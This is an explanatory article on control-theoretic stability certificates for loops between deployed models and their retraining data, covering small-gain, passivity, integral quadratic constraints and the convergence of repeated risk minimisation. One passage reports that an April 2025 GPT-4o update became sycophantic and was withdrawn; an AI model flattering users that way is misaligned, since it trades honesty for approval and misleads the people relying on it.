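# Stability certificates for loops between deployed models and their retraining data

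## What is the loop between a deployed model and its retraining data?

In a retraining loop, a deployed machine-learning model influences what people do, and its developer trains the next version on data about their behaviour. Recommender systems, credit scores, traffic forecasts and chatbots all run in such loops. The underlying effect is that a prediction can change what it predicts, which computer scientists now call performativity. Economists and sociologists studied this effect long before machine learning existed. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) traces it to Oskar Morgenstern in 1928 and Robert Merton in 1948.

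*Input–Output Stability* (Teel, Georgiou and colleagues, 2011) dates the relevant branch of control theory, the mathematics of feedback in engineering, to H. S. Black's electronic feedback amplifier of 1927. An amplifier whose output returns to its input may settle or howl, and engineers wanted to predict which without an exact description of every component. The question for retraining loops is whether the same tools can guarantee, from coarse facts about a model and its users, that repeated retraining stays within bounds.

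### Two blocks

In its simplest form, the loop has two parts. The learner turns data into a model, and the population turns the deployed model into data, such as clicks, purchases, ratings and text. Control engineers draw these parts as two blocks in a ring, with an extra arrow entering ahead of each block for disturbances from outside the loop. A platform can create such a disturbance itself. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment with a "sleep reminder" and treats the reminder as forced exploration, because it makes the recommender take in fresh data about its users.

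*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) defines the loop in a recommender system as one in which people's choices supply the training data and the system's outputs influence their next choices. Developers train language models on text from the web, some of which was written by earlier models. With chatbots, the loop can be more direct. OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used to train an April 2025 update of GPT-4o, according to its report *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

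The two-block picture combines several kinds of feedback in its population block, which is acceptable as long as one only needs to know how far the data move when the model moves. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) draws the whole decision pipeline as a block diagram and finds five places where a decision can feed back: who turns up, what those people are like, which features the system records about them, what outcomes they have, and the process that fits the model. For example, non-native speakers may give up on a voice assistant that misunderstands them and so disappear from its training data. A news feed can shift its readers' opinions, and a repaid loan raises the borrower's credit score.

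### The distribution map and its fixed points

The standard mathematical form of the population block comes from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020). A model is described by its parameters, a list of numbers θ. The distribution map D assigns to each θ the joint probability distribution D(θ) of the features and outcomes that people produce once the developer deploys that model. Ordinary supervised learning is the special case in which D(θ) is the same for every θ.

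Perdomo and colleagues assume that the map is fixed, so a given model must induce the same distribution whenever it is deployed. This assumption must be extended to cover users who change slowly or remember last year's model. They also assume that the developer doesn't know the map and can only sample it by deploying a model and collecting the resulting data. Farina and Perdomo point out that a large social media platform might gather hundreds of thousands of data points a day but deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. The platform would have plenty of data, but each deployment would provide information about the map at only one point.

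The learner block is retraining. Its idealised form is repeated risk minimisation, in which the developer chooses the model with the lowest average loss on the data that the current model induced:

θ(t+1) = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ(t))

The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly model θ does on example z, and E denotes the average over the distribution. This version of retraining is idealised because it assumes exact access to D(θ(t)), which no finite sample gives. It also discards the data from all earlier rounds.

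A performatively stable model is a fixed point of the retraining procedure. If it is deployed and then retrained on the data it induces, the result is the same model. This differs from a performatively optimal model, which has the lowest loss when each candidate is evaluated on the data it would itself induce.

Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show how the stable model and the optimal model can differ. A feature X is +1 or −1, the coin lands heads with probability 1/2 + μX + εθX, and the model forecasts 1/2 + θX. The parameter ε sets how strongly the forecast tilts the coin. Under squared loss, the stable model is θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one is θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ = ε = 0.2, these are 0.25 and 0.33. At X = 1, the stable model forecasts 75% heads, and heads come up 75% of the time. The optimal model is overconfident, forecasting 83% when the true frequency is 77%, but it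 has the lower average loss (0.183 against 0.188) because its forecast makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. Refitting once on the optimal model's data gives θ = 0.27, and further refits approach the stable value of 0.25.

### Predicted watch time

A model that consists of a single number is enough to show how the loop works. The example below is slightly adapted from one that Hardt (2026) uses in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* to study strong feedback. A platform predicts how long a visitor will watch a video and displays videos with a high predicted watch time more prominently, which affects how long people watch them. The setting is realistic, since Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond a Scalar* that watch time has become the primary engagement signal on short-video platforms and that its prediction directly shapes ranking and exposure.

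Suppose that the average watch time of a given video, in seconds, is

y = s + k·h

where h is the deployed prediction. The stable signal s is the part of the outcome that does not depend on the model, for instance the quality of the video. The feedback coefficient k is the share of the deployed prediction that reappears in the outcome (Hardt writes β). Under squared loss the best new prediction is the average outcome, so a full refit gives

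h(t+1) = s + k·h(t)

If k is not 1, this rule has exactly one fixed point, h* = s/(1 − k). Subtracting h* from both sides gives h(t+1) − h* = k·(h(t) − h*). Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the error, h(t) − h*, by k, and t rounds multiply it by k^t.

Take s = 10 seconds and a first prediction of 20 seconds.

| Rounds of retraining | Prediction with k = 0.8 | Prediction with k = 1.1 |
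|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 1 | 26.0 | 32.0 |
| 2 | 30.8 | 45.2 |
| 5 | 40.2 | 93.3 |
| 10 | 46.8 | 211.2 |
| 20 | 49.7 | 707.3 |

With k = 0.8, the fixed point is 50 seconds, and the initial error of 30 seconds falls to about 3.2 seconds after ten rounds. With k = 1.1, the formula puts the fixed point at −100 seconds, which is impossible for a watch time, and the distance from it grows about 2.6-fold in ten rounds. The second case is easier to interpret by comparing two platforms whose initial predictions differ by 10 seconds. After ten rounds, the difference grows to about 26 seconds with k = 1.1 but shrinks to about one second with k = 0.8.

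The example leaves out a lot. Viewers have limited time, so the response must stop being linear before a short clip reaches a predicted twelve minutes. A single figure for watch time is also a crude summary. Liu and colleagues note that ten seconds is nearly the whole of a 12-second video but an early exit from a 60-second one. The scalar version is still useful because every quantity in it is visible, including k, which determines the outcome.

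### Three meanings of "stable"

For the watch-time loop with constant s, any k between −1 and 1 makes the loop stable in all the usual senses. If the population responds less smoothly or the surroundings change, a loop can be stable in one sense but not in another.

The weakest sense of stability is that outputs stay bounded. Control theorists usually mean something like this. In Teel and colleagues' informal definition, small inputs to a stable system produce correspondingly small outputs. But a bounded loop may never settle. Schools often give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, and if the help works, the low prediction turns out to be wrong. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) recall a simplified case from the 2020 paper, where the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction exceeds 1/2 and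 1 otherwise. Retraining then makes the predictions alternate between 0 and 1 forever. They stay bounded, but no performatively stable model exists, and every refit is wrong about the data it produces.

By stability, people often mean instead that the models converge, with successive versions approaching a fixed point where retraining changes nothing. Performative stability is a property of the fixed point and doesn't guarantee that retraining reaches it. In the watch-time loop with k = 1.1, for example, retraining moves the model away from the fixed point unless it starts exactly there.

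A third sense is that the first model's influence dies out. If two copies of the loop start with different models in the same environment, the gap between them shrinks to zero. Hardt shows that this can happen even when the environment never settles. If the stable signal in the watch-time example alternates between 10 and 15 seconds from one round to the next, with k = 0.8, the predictions never converge. They end up alternating between about 61 and 64 seconds from any starting point, because the gap between two copies still shrinks by a fifth each round.

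The reverse also occurs in Hardt's idealised account of language models, where a model that the developer refits only on its own output does not change. Its versions converge trivially and keep every error of the first. Anyone worried that an early mistake will become permanent therefore needs the third kind of stability, which a proof of convergence may not establish.

None of the three guarantees a good outcome. At the fixed point of the watch-time loop with k = 0.8, the prediction of 50 seconds is correct on average, but the prediction itself causes 40 of those seconds. Perdomo and colleagues give a more troubling example, in which a bank charges a high interest rate to an applicant it judges risky, and the high rate makes default more likely. Retraining could settle on a model that predicts this default rate perfectly, and the borrower would still be paying a higher rate because of the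 prediction.

### Certificates and simulations

A stability certificate is a checkable condition on a loop's parts that, if met, guarantees a stated bound on the whole loop. Suppose we know only that k in the watch-time loop lies between −0.8 and 0.8 in every round and that s never exceeds 10 seconds in absolute value. Each new prediction is then at most 0.8 times the size of the previous one, plus 10 seconds. The series 10 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …) sums to 50, so the size of the prediction after t rounds is at most 0.8 to the power t times that of the first prediction, plus 50 seconds. This bound holds even if k varies within its range from week to week, and nobody has to know why users respond as they do. Teel and colleagues see the theory's strength in its need for "only rough information about the feedback components". Its best-known result, the small-gain theorem, requires the product of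 two amplification factors to be below 1.

Checking that each block is stable by itself is not enough, because two stable components can form an unstable loop, as Teel and colleagues note. The watch-time loop with k = 1.1 is unstable even though neither block could diverge alone. The population increases a prediction by a tenth and adds ten seconds, and the learner takes an average.

A simulation that happens not to diverge gives much weaker evidence of stability than a certificate does. It covers one model of the users, a handful of starting points and a finite number of rounds. If k = 1.01, the error grows by about 10% in ten rounds, which noise could easily hide, and takes about 70 rounds to double. At a few dozen deployments a year, doubling would take around two years, so even a long period without visible divergence in a live system would not show that the loop is stable.

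Simulations also need far more detail about people than a bound on k does. To simulate shoppers and music listeners, Barlacchi and colleagues had to specify the probability that a user accepts a recommendation, a formula for the appeal of every item, and the mix of items users choose from when unaided (40% generally popular items, 40% the user's own favourites, 20% unfamiliar ones). They acknowledge that such assumptions may limit how far the results generalise, and Pagan and colleagues criticise simulation studies in this area for using ad hoc models that are hard to compare. The findings also depend on what is compared. When Barlacchi and colleagues compared end states, heavier use of recommendations seemed to go with more varied individual consumption. When they held use constant and followed the loop through time, variety fell under every recommender they tried. A certificate would have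 revealed this fall only if someone had included a bound on variety.

Tests before launch are similarly limited, because favourable results can guarantee little about behaviour that nobody measured. The offline evaluations of OpenAI's April 2025 update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Three days after releasing the update, the company began withdrawing it because the model had become noticeably sycophantic, or too eager to please. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, may have combined to cause the problem. This was a single update, and it does not demonstrate a runaway loop.

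The guarantee in a certificate, however, depends on a condition about real people. If the platform believes that k is at most 0.8 but the true k is 1.1, the bound of 50 seconds is not guaranteed. Overestimating k is also a problem, because most such conditions are sufficient but not necessary. A platform that can establish only that k is at most 1.2 has no certificate, even if the true value is 0.5 and its predictions would have settled within a few rounds.

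## How do small-gain and passivity conditions certify a feedback loop?

Nyquist's criterion, which dates from the 1930s, is an exact stability test for loops made of linear parts that do not change over time. It is based on how much signals are amplified and delayed as they travel around the loop. A retraining loop needs a broader test because people's responses are not linear and change from month to month. Zames (1966), in *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems Part one*, extended the idea to nonlinear and time-varying loops, using "certain gross features of input-output behavior" that also concern amplification and delay.

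This approach treats a block as a map from input signals to output signals, without modeling its internal workings. A signal is a whole history, such as the predictions a platform deploys in rounds 0, 1, 2 and so on. The population block maps those predictions to a sequence of outcomes. The theory requires only that the block is causal, meaning that outcomes up to a given round do not depend on predictions from later rounds.

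### Norms and gains

A norm assigns a size to a signal. The ∞-norm is the largest absolute value the signal takes, and the 2-norm is the square root of the sum (or integral) of its squares. Teel and colleagues recommend the ∞-norm for problems with limits on amplitude and the 2-norm for problems about energy. A prediction that stays at 50 seconds forever has an ∞-norm of 50 and an infinite 2-norm. To handle signals of infinite size, analysts truncate them by keeping everything up to some time T and setting the rest to zero, and they require each bound to hold for every T.

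The gain of a block H is the smallest number g for which

‖H(u)‖ ≤ g·‖u‖

for every input u and every truncation time. A block that doubles its input has gain 2. A block that repeats its input one round later has gain 1 in both norms, since shifting a signal does not enlarge it.

The incremental gain is the smallest g for which ‖H(u) − H(u′)‖ ≤ g·‖u − u′‖ for every pair of inputs. The two gains are equal for a linear block but can differ widely for a nonlinear one. Zames proved parallel results for both, under the names boundedness and continuity.

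### The small-gain theorem

Let two blocks with gains g1 and g2 form a ring, with disturbances u1 and u2 entering ahead of them. Each block receives its own disturbance plus the other block's output:

e1 = u1 + H2(e2)

e2 = u2 + H1(e1)

The small-gain theorem states that if g1·g2 < 1, the loop has finite gain from the disturbances to every signal inside it. The proof follows a signal once around the ring. By the triangle inequality and the definition of gain,

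‖e1‖ ≤ ‖u1‖ + g2·‖e2‖

‖e2‖ ≤ ‖u2‖ + g1·‖e1‖

Substituting the second line into the first gives ‖e1‖ ≤ ‖u1‖ + g2·‖u2‖ + g1·g2·‖e1‖. Moving the last term to the left and dividing by 1 − g1·g2 gives

‖e1‖ ≤ (‖u1‖ + g2·‖u2‖) / (1 − g1·g2)

The subtraction is valid because truncation keeps the norm of e1 finite up to time T, even if the signal later grows without limit. The right-hand side of the bound depends on T only through the disturbances, so the bound holds for all time. If g1·g2 is 1 or more, the division fails and the argument proves neither stability nor instability.

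If the two blocks in a loop have gains of 2 and 0.4, the loop gain is 0.8. A disturbance then grows at most fivefold at the point where it enters, because 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5, where each successive term is another trip around the loop. A disturbance entering ahead of the first block may reach the second at ten times its original size, because the first block doubles it. The bound at the entry point rises to 10 at a loop gain of 0.9 and 100 at 0.99, so a loop that barely meets the small-gain condition may still amplify disturbances greatly.

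In the watch-time loop with k = 0.8, the population has gain 0.8, the learner has gain 1, and the stable signal s is the disturbance. If we ignore the first prediction, the theorem gives the same 50-second bound as before.

One easily overlooked condition is that the equations of the ring must have a solution that depends causally on the disturbances. Teel and colleagues give an example in which two blocks each return their input unchanged and without delay, so the equations have a solution only if the two disturbances cancel exactly. Retraining avoids this problem because a developer can fit a model only to data that already exist.

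Applying the same proof to the difference between two copies of the loop gives an incremental version, with incremental gains in place of ordinary ones. This is the version that can show that the first model's influence dies out. Two platforms that differ only in their first model differ by a single disturbance in round 0. If the product of the incremental gains in the 2-norm is below 1, the squared gap between the platforms has a finite sum over all rounds, so the gap shrinks to zero. In the ∞-norm, the same calculation shows only that the gap stays bounded.

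The schools example, where the outcome drops from 1 to 0 once the prediction exceeds 1/2, shows how much the choice between the two versions matters. *ME 450* (Schuster, 2024) teaches the textbook form of the theorem, which allows each block a constant offset β as well as a gain g, so that ‖H(u)‖ ≤ g·‖u‖ + β. In the ∞-norm, the schools' response has gain 0 and offset 1. The loop gain is therefore 0, the smallest possible, but this guarantees only that the predictions stay bounded, not that they stop alternating. The incremental gain is unbounded, because predictions of 0.499 and 0.501 lead to outcomes 1 apart, and the ratio of the outcome gap to the prediction gap grows without limit as the two predictions approach the cutoff from opposite sides.

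Engineers often use the small-gain theorem to account for what their model leaves out. In an example from Teel and colleagues, a designer has stabilised a machine on the assumption that its actuator, the part that carries out commands, responds instantly. The real actuator lags by an amount proportional to a small number ε. The designer can treat this lag as a second block with gain ε·γ2. If the rest of the system has gain γ1, the theorem guarantees that the machine remains stable when ε < 1/(γ1·γ2). The designer needs a bound on the actuator's response but doesn't need a detailed model of it.

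### Negative feedback and passivity

A gain measures only size, so the loop gain doesn't show whether feedback reinforces a disturbance or opposes it. For example, suppose a room's temperature differs from its target by x degrees and, without a controller, the difference follows dx/dt = −x + u, where time is in hours and u represents outside influences. A constant u of 1 produces a difference that settles at 1 degree, and the room's gain is 1. Adding a heating and cooling system that responds with −9x gives a loop gain of 9, far above the small-gain limit, yet the combined system follows dx/dt = −10x + u, and a constant u of 1 now moves the temperature by only a tenth of a degree. If the controller is wired backwards, so that it responds with +9x, the loop gain is still 9, but the system follows dx/dt = 8x + u and the difference grows without bound.

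A block with input u and output y is passive if ⟨u, y⟩, the sum of the products of input and output from the start to time T, is nonnegative for every T. The term comes from electrical circuits, where voltage times current is power, and a passive component cannot release more energy than it has absorbed. Output strict passivity is stronger and requires ⟨u, y⟩ ≥ ε·‖y‖² for some ε > 0. The norm here must be the 2-norm, since the argument relies on sums of products.

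Suppose that the first block is output strictly passive, the second is passive, and the feedback is negative, so that the first block receives e1 = u1 − y2 and the second receives y1. Then u1 = e1 + y2, and

⟨u1, y1⟩ = ⟨e1, y1⟩ + ⟨y2, y1⟩ ≥ ε·‖y1‖²

The first term on the right of the equals sign is at least ε·‖y1‖², and the second is at least zero because y1 and y2 are the second block's input and output. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the left side by ‖u1‖·‖y1‖. Dividing by ‖y1‖ leaves

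‖y1‖ ≤ ‖u1‖/ε

This bound does not depend on the second block's gain. In the room example, the controller remains passive even if its response is multiplied by a thousand, so the same guarantee holds.

This short version bounds one output and allows one disturbance. Bounding the whole loop with disturbances at both points requires slightly stricter passivity conditions. Teel and colleagues list three sufficient combinations for blocks in negative feedback: both are output strictly passive, both are input strictly passive (the same property with ‖u‖² in place of ‖y‖²), or one is passive and the other is both input and output strictly passive.

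Delay undermines this reasoning, because a block that repeats its input one step later isn't passive. For the input 1, −1 it returns 0, 1, and the accumulated product of input and output is −1. In the room, a controller that responds with −9x but acts about 11 minutes late overcorrects so badly that the temperature swings grow. With a response of −0.8x, no delay can destabilise the room, because a pure delay has gain 1 and leaves the loop gain at 0.8. The small-gain theorem's limit is low because its guarantee covers every sign and every delay. Each model learns from the responses to an earlier one, so retraining always involves delay, and a passivity argument about a population that learns must account for it.

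### Graphs and sectors

The small-gain and passivity theorems rest on the same geometric fact. Each block defines a set of input–output pairs, and both sets can be plotted on the same axes if the second block's input and output are exchanged. Without disturbances, any signal in the closed loop must belong to both sets. With disturbances, the loop's signals correspond to a point in each set, and the distance between the two points equals the size of the disturbances. The loop is therefore stable exactly when only small signals in one set lie near the other set. Teel and colleagues call this the graph separation theorem. Its condition is both necessary and sufficient for stability, unlike those of the small-gain and passivity theorems.

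Engineers rarely check directly whether the two blocks' sets of input-output pairs are far enough apart, because that requires complete knowledge of both sets. Instead, they confine each set to a simple region. Finite gain confines a block's pairs to a cone around the input axis, and passivity confines them roughly to the two quadrants where input and output have the same sign. The loop is stable if the regions are far enough apart, but a stable loop can fail this test if the regions are much larger than the sets inside them.

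A narrower region helps when the response is roughly known. Suppose the feedback always lies between −0.372 and −0.214 times its input. One can treat the midpoint, −0.293, as known and move it into the other block, which leaves an uncertain remainder of at most 0.079 times the input in either direction. The small-gain theorem then applies to the remainder. This step leads to the circle theorem, a classical result for loops that join a linear block to an instantaneous nonlinear response.

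Those limits come from an example in Teel and colleagues where the linear block, with transfer function 175/((s − 1)(s + 4)²), is unstable by itself. The ordinary small-gain theorem does not apply because the block has no finite gain. The circle theorem certifies the loop for any response within the limits, including one that varies over time. If the feedback is a constant multiple of the signal, a direct calculation shows that any multiple between about −0.41 and −0.09 stabilises the loop. The loop is unstable if the feedback is too strong, and also if it is too weak, because the block needs feedback to stabilise it.

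### Stored energy

Dissipativity puts gain and passivity into a common form and also accounts for a block's memory. It builds on the Lyapunov function, the standard tool for proving stability. A Lyapunov function is a quantity that never increases as a system evolves, like the energy of a ball rolling with friction in a bowl. Willems (2006) points out that Lyapunov functions apply to closed systems, while the parts of a feedback loop are open to one another. Dissipativity generalises the idea to open parts.

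The definition in van der Schaft (2017), in *Dissipative Systems Theory*, has two ingredients. The supply rate s(u, y) gives the energy flowing into the block at each moment as a function of its input and output. The storage function S(x), which is never negative, gives the energy held in the block's internal state x. The block is dissipative if

S(x(t₁)) ≤ S(x(t₀)) + ∫ s(u, y) dt

with the integral running from t₀ to t₁. In words, the stored energy never rises by more than the energy supplied. For a retraining loop x might stand for viewers' habits, and "energy" is any bookkeeping quantity that satisfies the inequality. With s = u·y the definition gives passivity. With s = ½γ²|u|² − ½|y|² it gives a gain of at most γ in the 2-norm. Van der Schaft proves that a suitable storage function exists exactly when the energy that one could extract from the block is finite for every starting state.

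Both stability theorems then become calculations with two stores. In negative feedback between passive blocks, whatever energy one block takes in, the other gives up. The supply rates cancel, and the total S1 + S2 cannot increase when there are no outside disturbances. For the small-gain theorem one needs an exchange rate a between the two kinds of energy. If each block's output is the other's input, the total S1 + a·S2 changes at a rate of at most

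½(g1² − a)·|y2|² + ½(a·g2² − 1)·|y1|²

Neither term is positive if a lies between g1² and 1/g2². With g1 = 2 and g2 = 0.4, this range is 4 to 6.25, so a = 5 works. If g1·g2 exceeds 1, the range is empty and no value of a works.

In practice, the hard part is showing that a block has the property. A user simulator can predict well without being dissipative, even if the users are. *Control-Oriented System Identification* (Sivaranjani, Shi and colleagues, 2025) surveys ways to fit models that keep such properties. A developer can build the property into the model's structure, penalise violations during training, or impose it as a hard constraint. Each method gives a guarantee about the fitted model, but extending that guarantee to real people requires evidence that the model's errors are small.

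### Combining partial facts about a block

A block usually has several known properties, none of them decisive. Users' response might have a limited gain, level off at high values and never reverse direction. Megretski and Rantzer (1995), in *System Analysis via Integral Quadratic Constraints*, developed a way to use all such facts in one test. They divide the loop into a known, stable, linear block G and a block Δ that contains everything nonlinear, varying or uncertain. Each fact about Δ takes the form of an inequality between its input v and output w:

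∫ z(ω)* Π(ω) z(ω) dω ≥ 0, where z(ω) = (v̂(ω), ŵ(ω))

The hats denote Fourier transforms, which split a signal into frequencies ω, and the star denotes the conjugate transpose. Π is a matrix that encodes the fact. If Π has 1 and −1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the inequality means that w has no more energy than v, which is a gain bound of 1. If Π has zeros on its diagonal and ones elsewhere, the inequality expresses passivity.

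The loop is stable if G satisfies the opposite inequality at every frequency, with some margin. The theorem also requires that the loop remain well defined, and that the constraint on Δ still hold, when one scales Δ by any factor τ from 0 to 1. The proof starts at τ = 0, where Δ has no effect and the loop is stable because G is. The two inequalities together bound the loop's response by the same constant for every τ. This means τ can increase by a fixed step without destroying stability, so finitely many steps reach τ = 1.

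If Δ satisfies several constraints, it also satisfies any sum of them with non-negative weights. Finding weights that make the test succeed is a convex optimisation problem, which computers solve efficiently. Megretski and Rantzer show that if no weights work, some bounded block satisfies every constraint and still destabilises the loop. A failed search therefore means that the constraints are too weak to guarantee stability, although the loop with the actual block may be stable.

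The worked example shows how much each extra fact helps. A controller with adjustable strength k acts on a machine through an actuator that saturates (its output cannot go beyond ±1) and possibly through an unknown delay.

| Facts used in the test | Strengths k certified as stable |
|---|---|
| Saturation and delay together have gain at most 1 | below 1.37 |
| No delay, and the actuator's output lies between zero and its input | below 8.12 |
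| The same, and the saturation curve does not change over time | below 8.90 |
| The same, and the curve is symmetric and never decreases | every positive k |

The loop without delay is stable at any strength. The small-gain theorem, which gives the first row, would certify it only up to 1.37 because it uses none of the other facts, but that limit holds for delays of any length. Megretski and Rantzer included a known maximum delay among the facts and obtained a limit on k that depends on that maximum.

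Many integral quadratic constraints hold only over a signal's entire history, whereas the dissipation inequality holds from the start up to any given time. *A Dissipation Inequality Formulation for Stability Analysis with Integral Quadratic Constraints* (Seiler, Packard and Balas, 2010) connects the two frameworks.

### Memory and nonlinear gains

Representing a loop's past as a constant offset gives a loose bound. Suppose the first prediction in the watch-time loop is 20 seconds. If we treat it as an offset in the learner, the small-gain formula bounds every later prediction by (10 + 20)/(1 − 0.8) = 150 seconds. The bound worked out earlier, 0.8^t × 20 + 50, starts at 70 seconds and falls towards 50. It is tighter because it accounts for the fading effect of the first prediction.

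Input-to-state stability makes this kind of bound the definition. A system with state x and input u has the property if

|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(‖u‖∞)

Here β grows with the size of the initial state and shrinks to zero as time passes, while the gain function γ starts at zero and increases with the input. Eduardo Sontag, who introduced the concept in 1989, explains it to mean that small inputs eventually produce small outputs and the system doesn't overshoot much on the way.

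Because γ can be a curve, the definition covers blocks that amplify small and large signals by different factors. Jiang, Teel and Praly (1994), in *Small-Gain Theorem for ISS Systems and Applications*, proved a small-gain theorem for two such systems in a loop. The theorem applies one gain function after the other to a signal size r, and the result must be smaller than r by a margin that grows without limit as r does. For constant gains, this condition reduces to g1·g2 < 1.

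A simple loop shows why the margin must grow. Let x(t+1) = x(t) − 1 + e^(−x(t)) + d for positive x. Without the disturbance d, x shrinks every round. With d constant at 1, the rule becomes x(t+1) = x(t) + e^(−x(t)), and x increases forever, though ever more slowly. The loop's own reduction never exceeds one unit per round, so a disturbance of one unit is enough to cancel it.

Curved gains can also certify loops for which no constant gain exists. Teel and colleagues describe a block whose output can grow exponentially, up to ε·(e^r − 1) for an input of size r. This block is dangerous only for large inputs, which its partner cannot supply because its output never exceeds a fixed amount m. The condition for the pair is ε < 1/(e^m − 1), or about 0.16 when m = 2.

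Jiang and colleagues also allow the condition to fail for small signals, as long as it holds for all signals above some size. The loop then ends up within a bounded region but may not settle at a point. For example, in the watch-time loop with k = 1.1 and a 60-second video that nobody watches twice, the average outcome is s + 1.1h or 60 seconds, whichever is smaller. The gain exceeds 1 for short watch times, but no prediction after the first can exceed 60 seconds. If the first prediction is 20 seconds and s = 10, the next three are 32, 45.2 and 59.7 seconds, and all later ones are 60. Any other positive s leads to the same limit, so the loop converges, but its final prediction carries no information about the quality of the video.

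### The choice of norm

A loop with several interacting quantities can pass the small-gain test in one norm and fail it in another. Suppose that video A plays automatically after video B, so that a one-second error in the prediction for B shifts A's watch time by two seconds. Write a and b for the errors in the two predictions, and let each refit give

a(t+1) = 0.5·a(t) + 2·b(t)

b(t+1) = 0.5·b(t)

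If the size of the error is the larger of |a| and |b|, one round can multiply it by as much as 2.5, so the test fails. Suppose instead that errors in B count ten times as heavily, which makes the size the larger of |a| and 10·|b|. The first equation then contributes at most 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 times the previous size, and the second contributes at most 0.5 times. The loop gain is therefore 0.7, which is below 1, so the test certifies the loop.

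Both calculations are correct, but they describe different aspects of the loop. If B starts with an error of 10 seconds and A with none, the error in A is 20, 20, 15, 10 and 6.25 seconds over the next five rounds. The error dies out, as the second norm guarantees, but it rises first, as the first norm reflects. An operator who cares about the worst error that viewers ever encounter therefore cannot choose a norm merely because the loop passes the test in that norm.

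The norm must also stay the same in every round. Suppose the videos swap roles in alternate rounds, with A playing before B. Each arrangement is stable by itself, and each has a weighting that proves it, but alternating between them multiplies some errors by about 4.5 every two rounds. A certificate for a population that changes its behaviour therefore needs a single norm that works for all the behaviours it might adopt.

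Worst-case bounds become even less accurate when an analyst computes a block's gain from the gains of its parts. In *Stability-Certified Reinforcement Learning via Spectral Normalization*, Takase, Yoshikawa and colleagues (2020) bounded the gain of a neural network that controls a machine by multiplying the largest amplification factor of each layer. They then scaled the layers so that the product stayed below the reciprocal of the machine's gain. The product overstates the network's gain when no signal can receive the largest amplification at every layer. They describe the resulting condition as highly conservative, meaning that it rejects many controllers that would be stable, and warn that it may leave the controller too weak to perform well. The condition also does not apply to a machine without a finite gain, such as a pendulum balanced upright.

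Their alternative is a local test, applied after the network is trained. It uses tighter bounds that hold only near the intended operating point, and certifies a region of starting states from which the system returns to that point. Hilborne, Lanzon and Khong (2025) take a related approach to feedback loops that are not stable under every input, and give examples that remain stable when the total energy of the disturbances is below a threshold. Such a result suits a population that responds mildly to small changes and sharply to large ones, but anyone relying on it must also show that the disturbances stay below the threshold.

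## Is the standard convergence condition for retraining a small-gain condition?

In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining by repeated risk minimisation converges if εβ/γ < 1, where ε describes the population and β and γ describe the loss that the learner minimises. Like a small-gain condition, this requires a product of factors to stay below 1. They did not use control theory, but each factor belongs to one of the two blocks of the retraining loop.

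### The theorem

The sensitivity ε limits how far the data can move when the model moves:

W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε·‖θ − θ′‖

Here W₁ is the Wasserstein-1 distance, also known as the earth mover's distance. If two distributions are piles of earth, W₁ is the smallest average distance the earth must be carried to turn one pile into the other. If every viewer watches three seconds longer, the W₁ distance between the old and new distributions of watch times is 3 seconds.

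The other two constants concern the gradient of the loss, the list of its slopes with respect to the model's parameters. When a data point moves by one unit, the gradient at a fixed model changes by at most β. (Hardt's feedback coefficient, also written β, is a different quantity.) The constant γ measures curvature. A loss is γ-strongly convex if it curves upwards by at least γ in every direction, so it has a single lowest point.

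Let G(θ) be the model that results from refitting on the data that θ induces. The theorem states that

‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ ρ·‖θ − θ′‖, with ρ = εβ/γ

If ρ < 1, there is exactly one performatively stable model. Retraining approaches it from any starting point, and after t rounds the remaining distance is at most ρ^t times the initial one.

### The proof

Suppose two platforms have identical populations, and one deploys θ while the other deploys θ′. Their refitted models are a = G(θ) and b = G(θ′). By the definition of ε, the platforms' data differ by at most ε·‖θ − θ′‖.

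Moving a data point by a distance r changes the gradient at b by at most βr. The average gradients at b on the two platforms' data therefore differ by at most β times the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of data. Because b is the best model for the second platform's data, its average gradient there is zero, so its average gradient on the first platform's data has size at most βε·‖θ − θ′‖.

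The last step uses curvature. The model a is the best on the first platform's data, so the average gradient there is zero at a and grows by at least γ per unit of distance from a. At b it has size at least γ·‖a − b‖. Putting the two bounds together gives

γ·‖a − b‖ ≤ βε·‖θ − θ′‖

and dividing by γ gives the theorem. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *The Reflexivity Threshold*, use the same curvature argument for several learners at once.

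Convergence follows from comparing the loop with a copy of itself that runs one round ahead. The gap between successive models shrinks by the factor ρ each round, so the steps have a total length of at most ‖θ(1) − θ(0)‖/(1 − ρ). Because this length is finite, the models converge. The comparison requires the distribution map to stay the same from round to round, but the first model's influence fades even if the map changes.

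In the earlier biased coin example, β and γ are both 2, so ρ = ε = 0.2, and each refit removes exactly four fifths of the remaining distance to the stable model. In the watch-time loop, ρ = |k|. The theorem gives the true rate in both cases.

### Reading ρ as a loop gain

The population block maps models to distributions, and its incremental gain is at most ε. The learner block maps distributions to models, and the last two steps of the proof bound its incremental gain by β/γ. The one-round delay before the next deployment has gain 1. The loop gain is therefore at most ρ, and ρ < 1 is the small-gain condition for differences between models. The Wasserstein distance can be used to define these gains because it acts as a norm on differences between distributions.

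Reading the 2020 theorem as a small-gain condition is an interpretation, since the paper presents it as a contraction result. Farina and Perdomo come close to this reading when they describe convergent retraining as a feedback loop with a Lipschitz constant below 1, as do Mahrous and Di Pietro, who call the quantity in their own condition the "largest asymptotic amplification factor of the feedback network". There is also a precedent in a neighbouring field, where *Control Interpretations for First-Order Optimization Methods* (2017) treats an optimisation algorithm as a feedback loop and applies the small-gain theorem to its rate of convergence.

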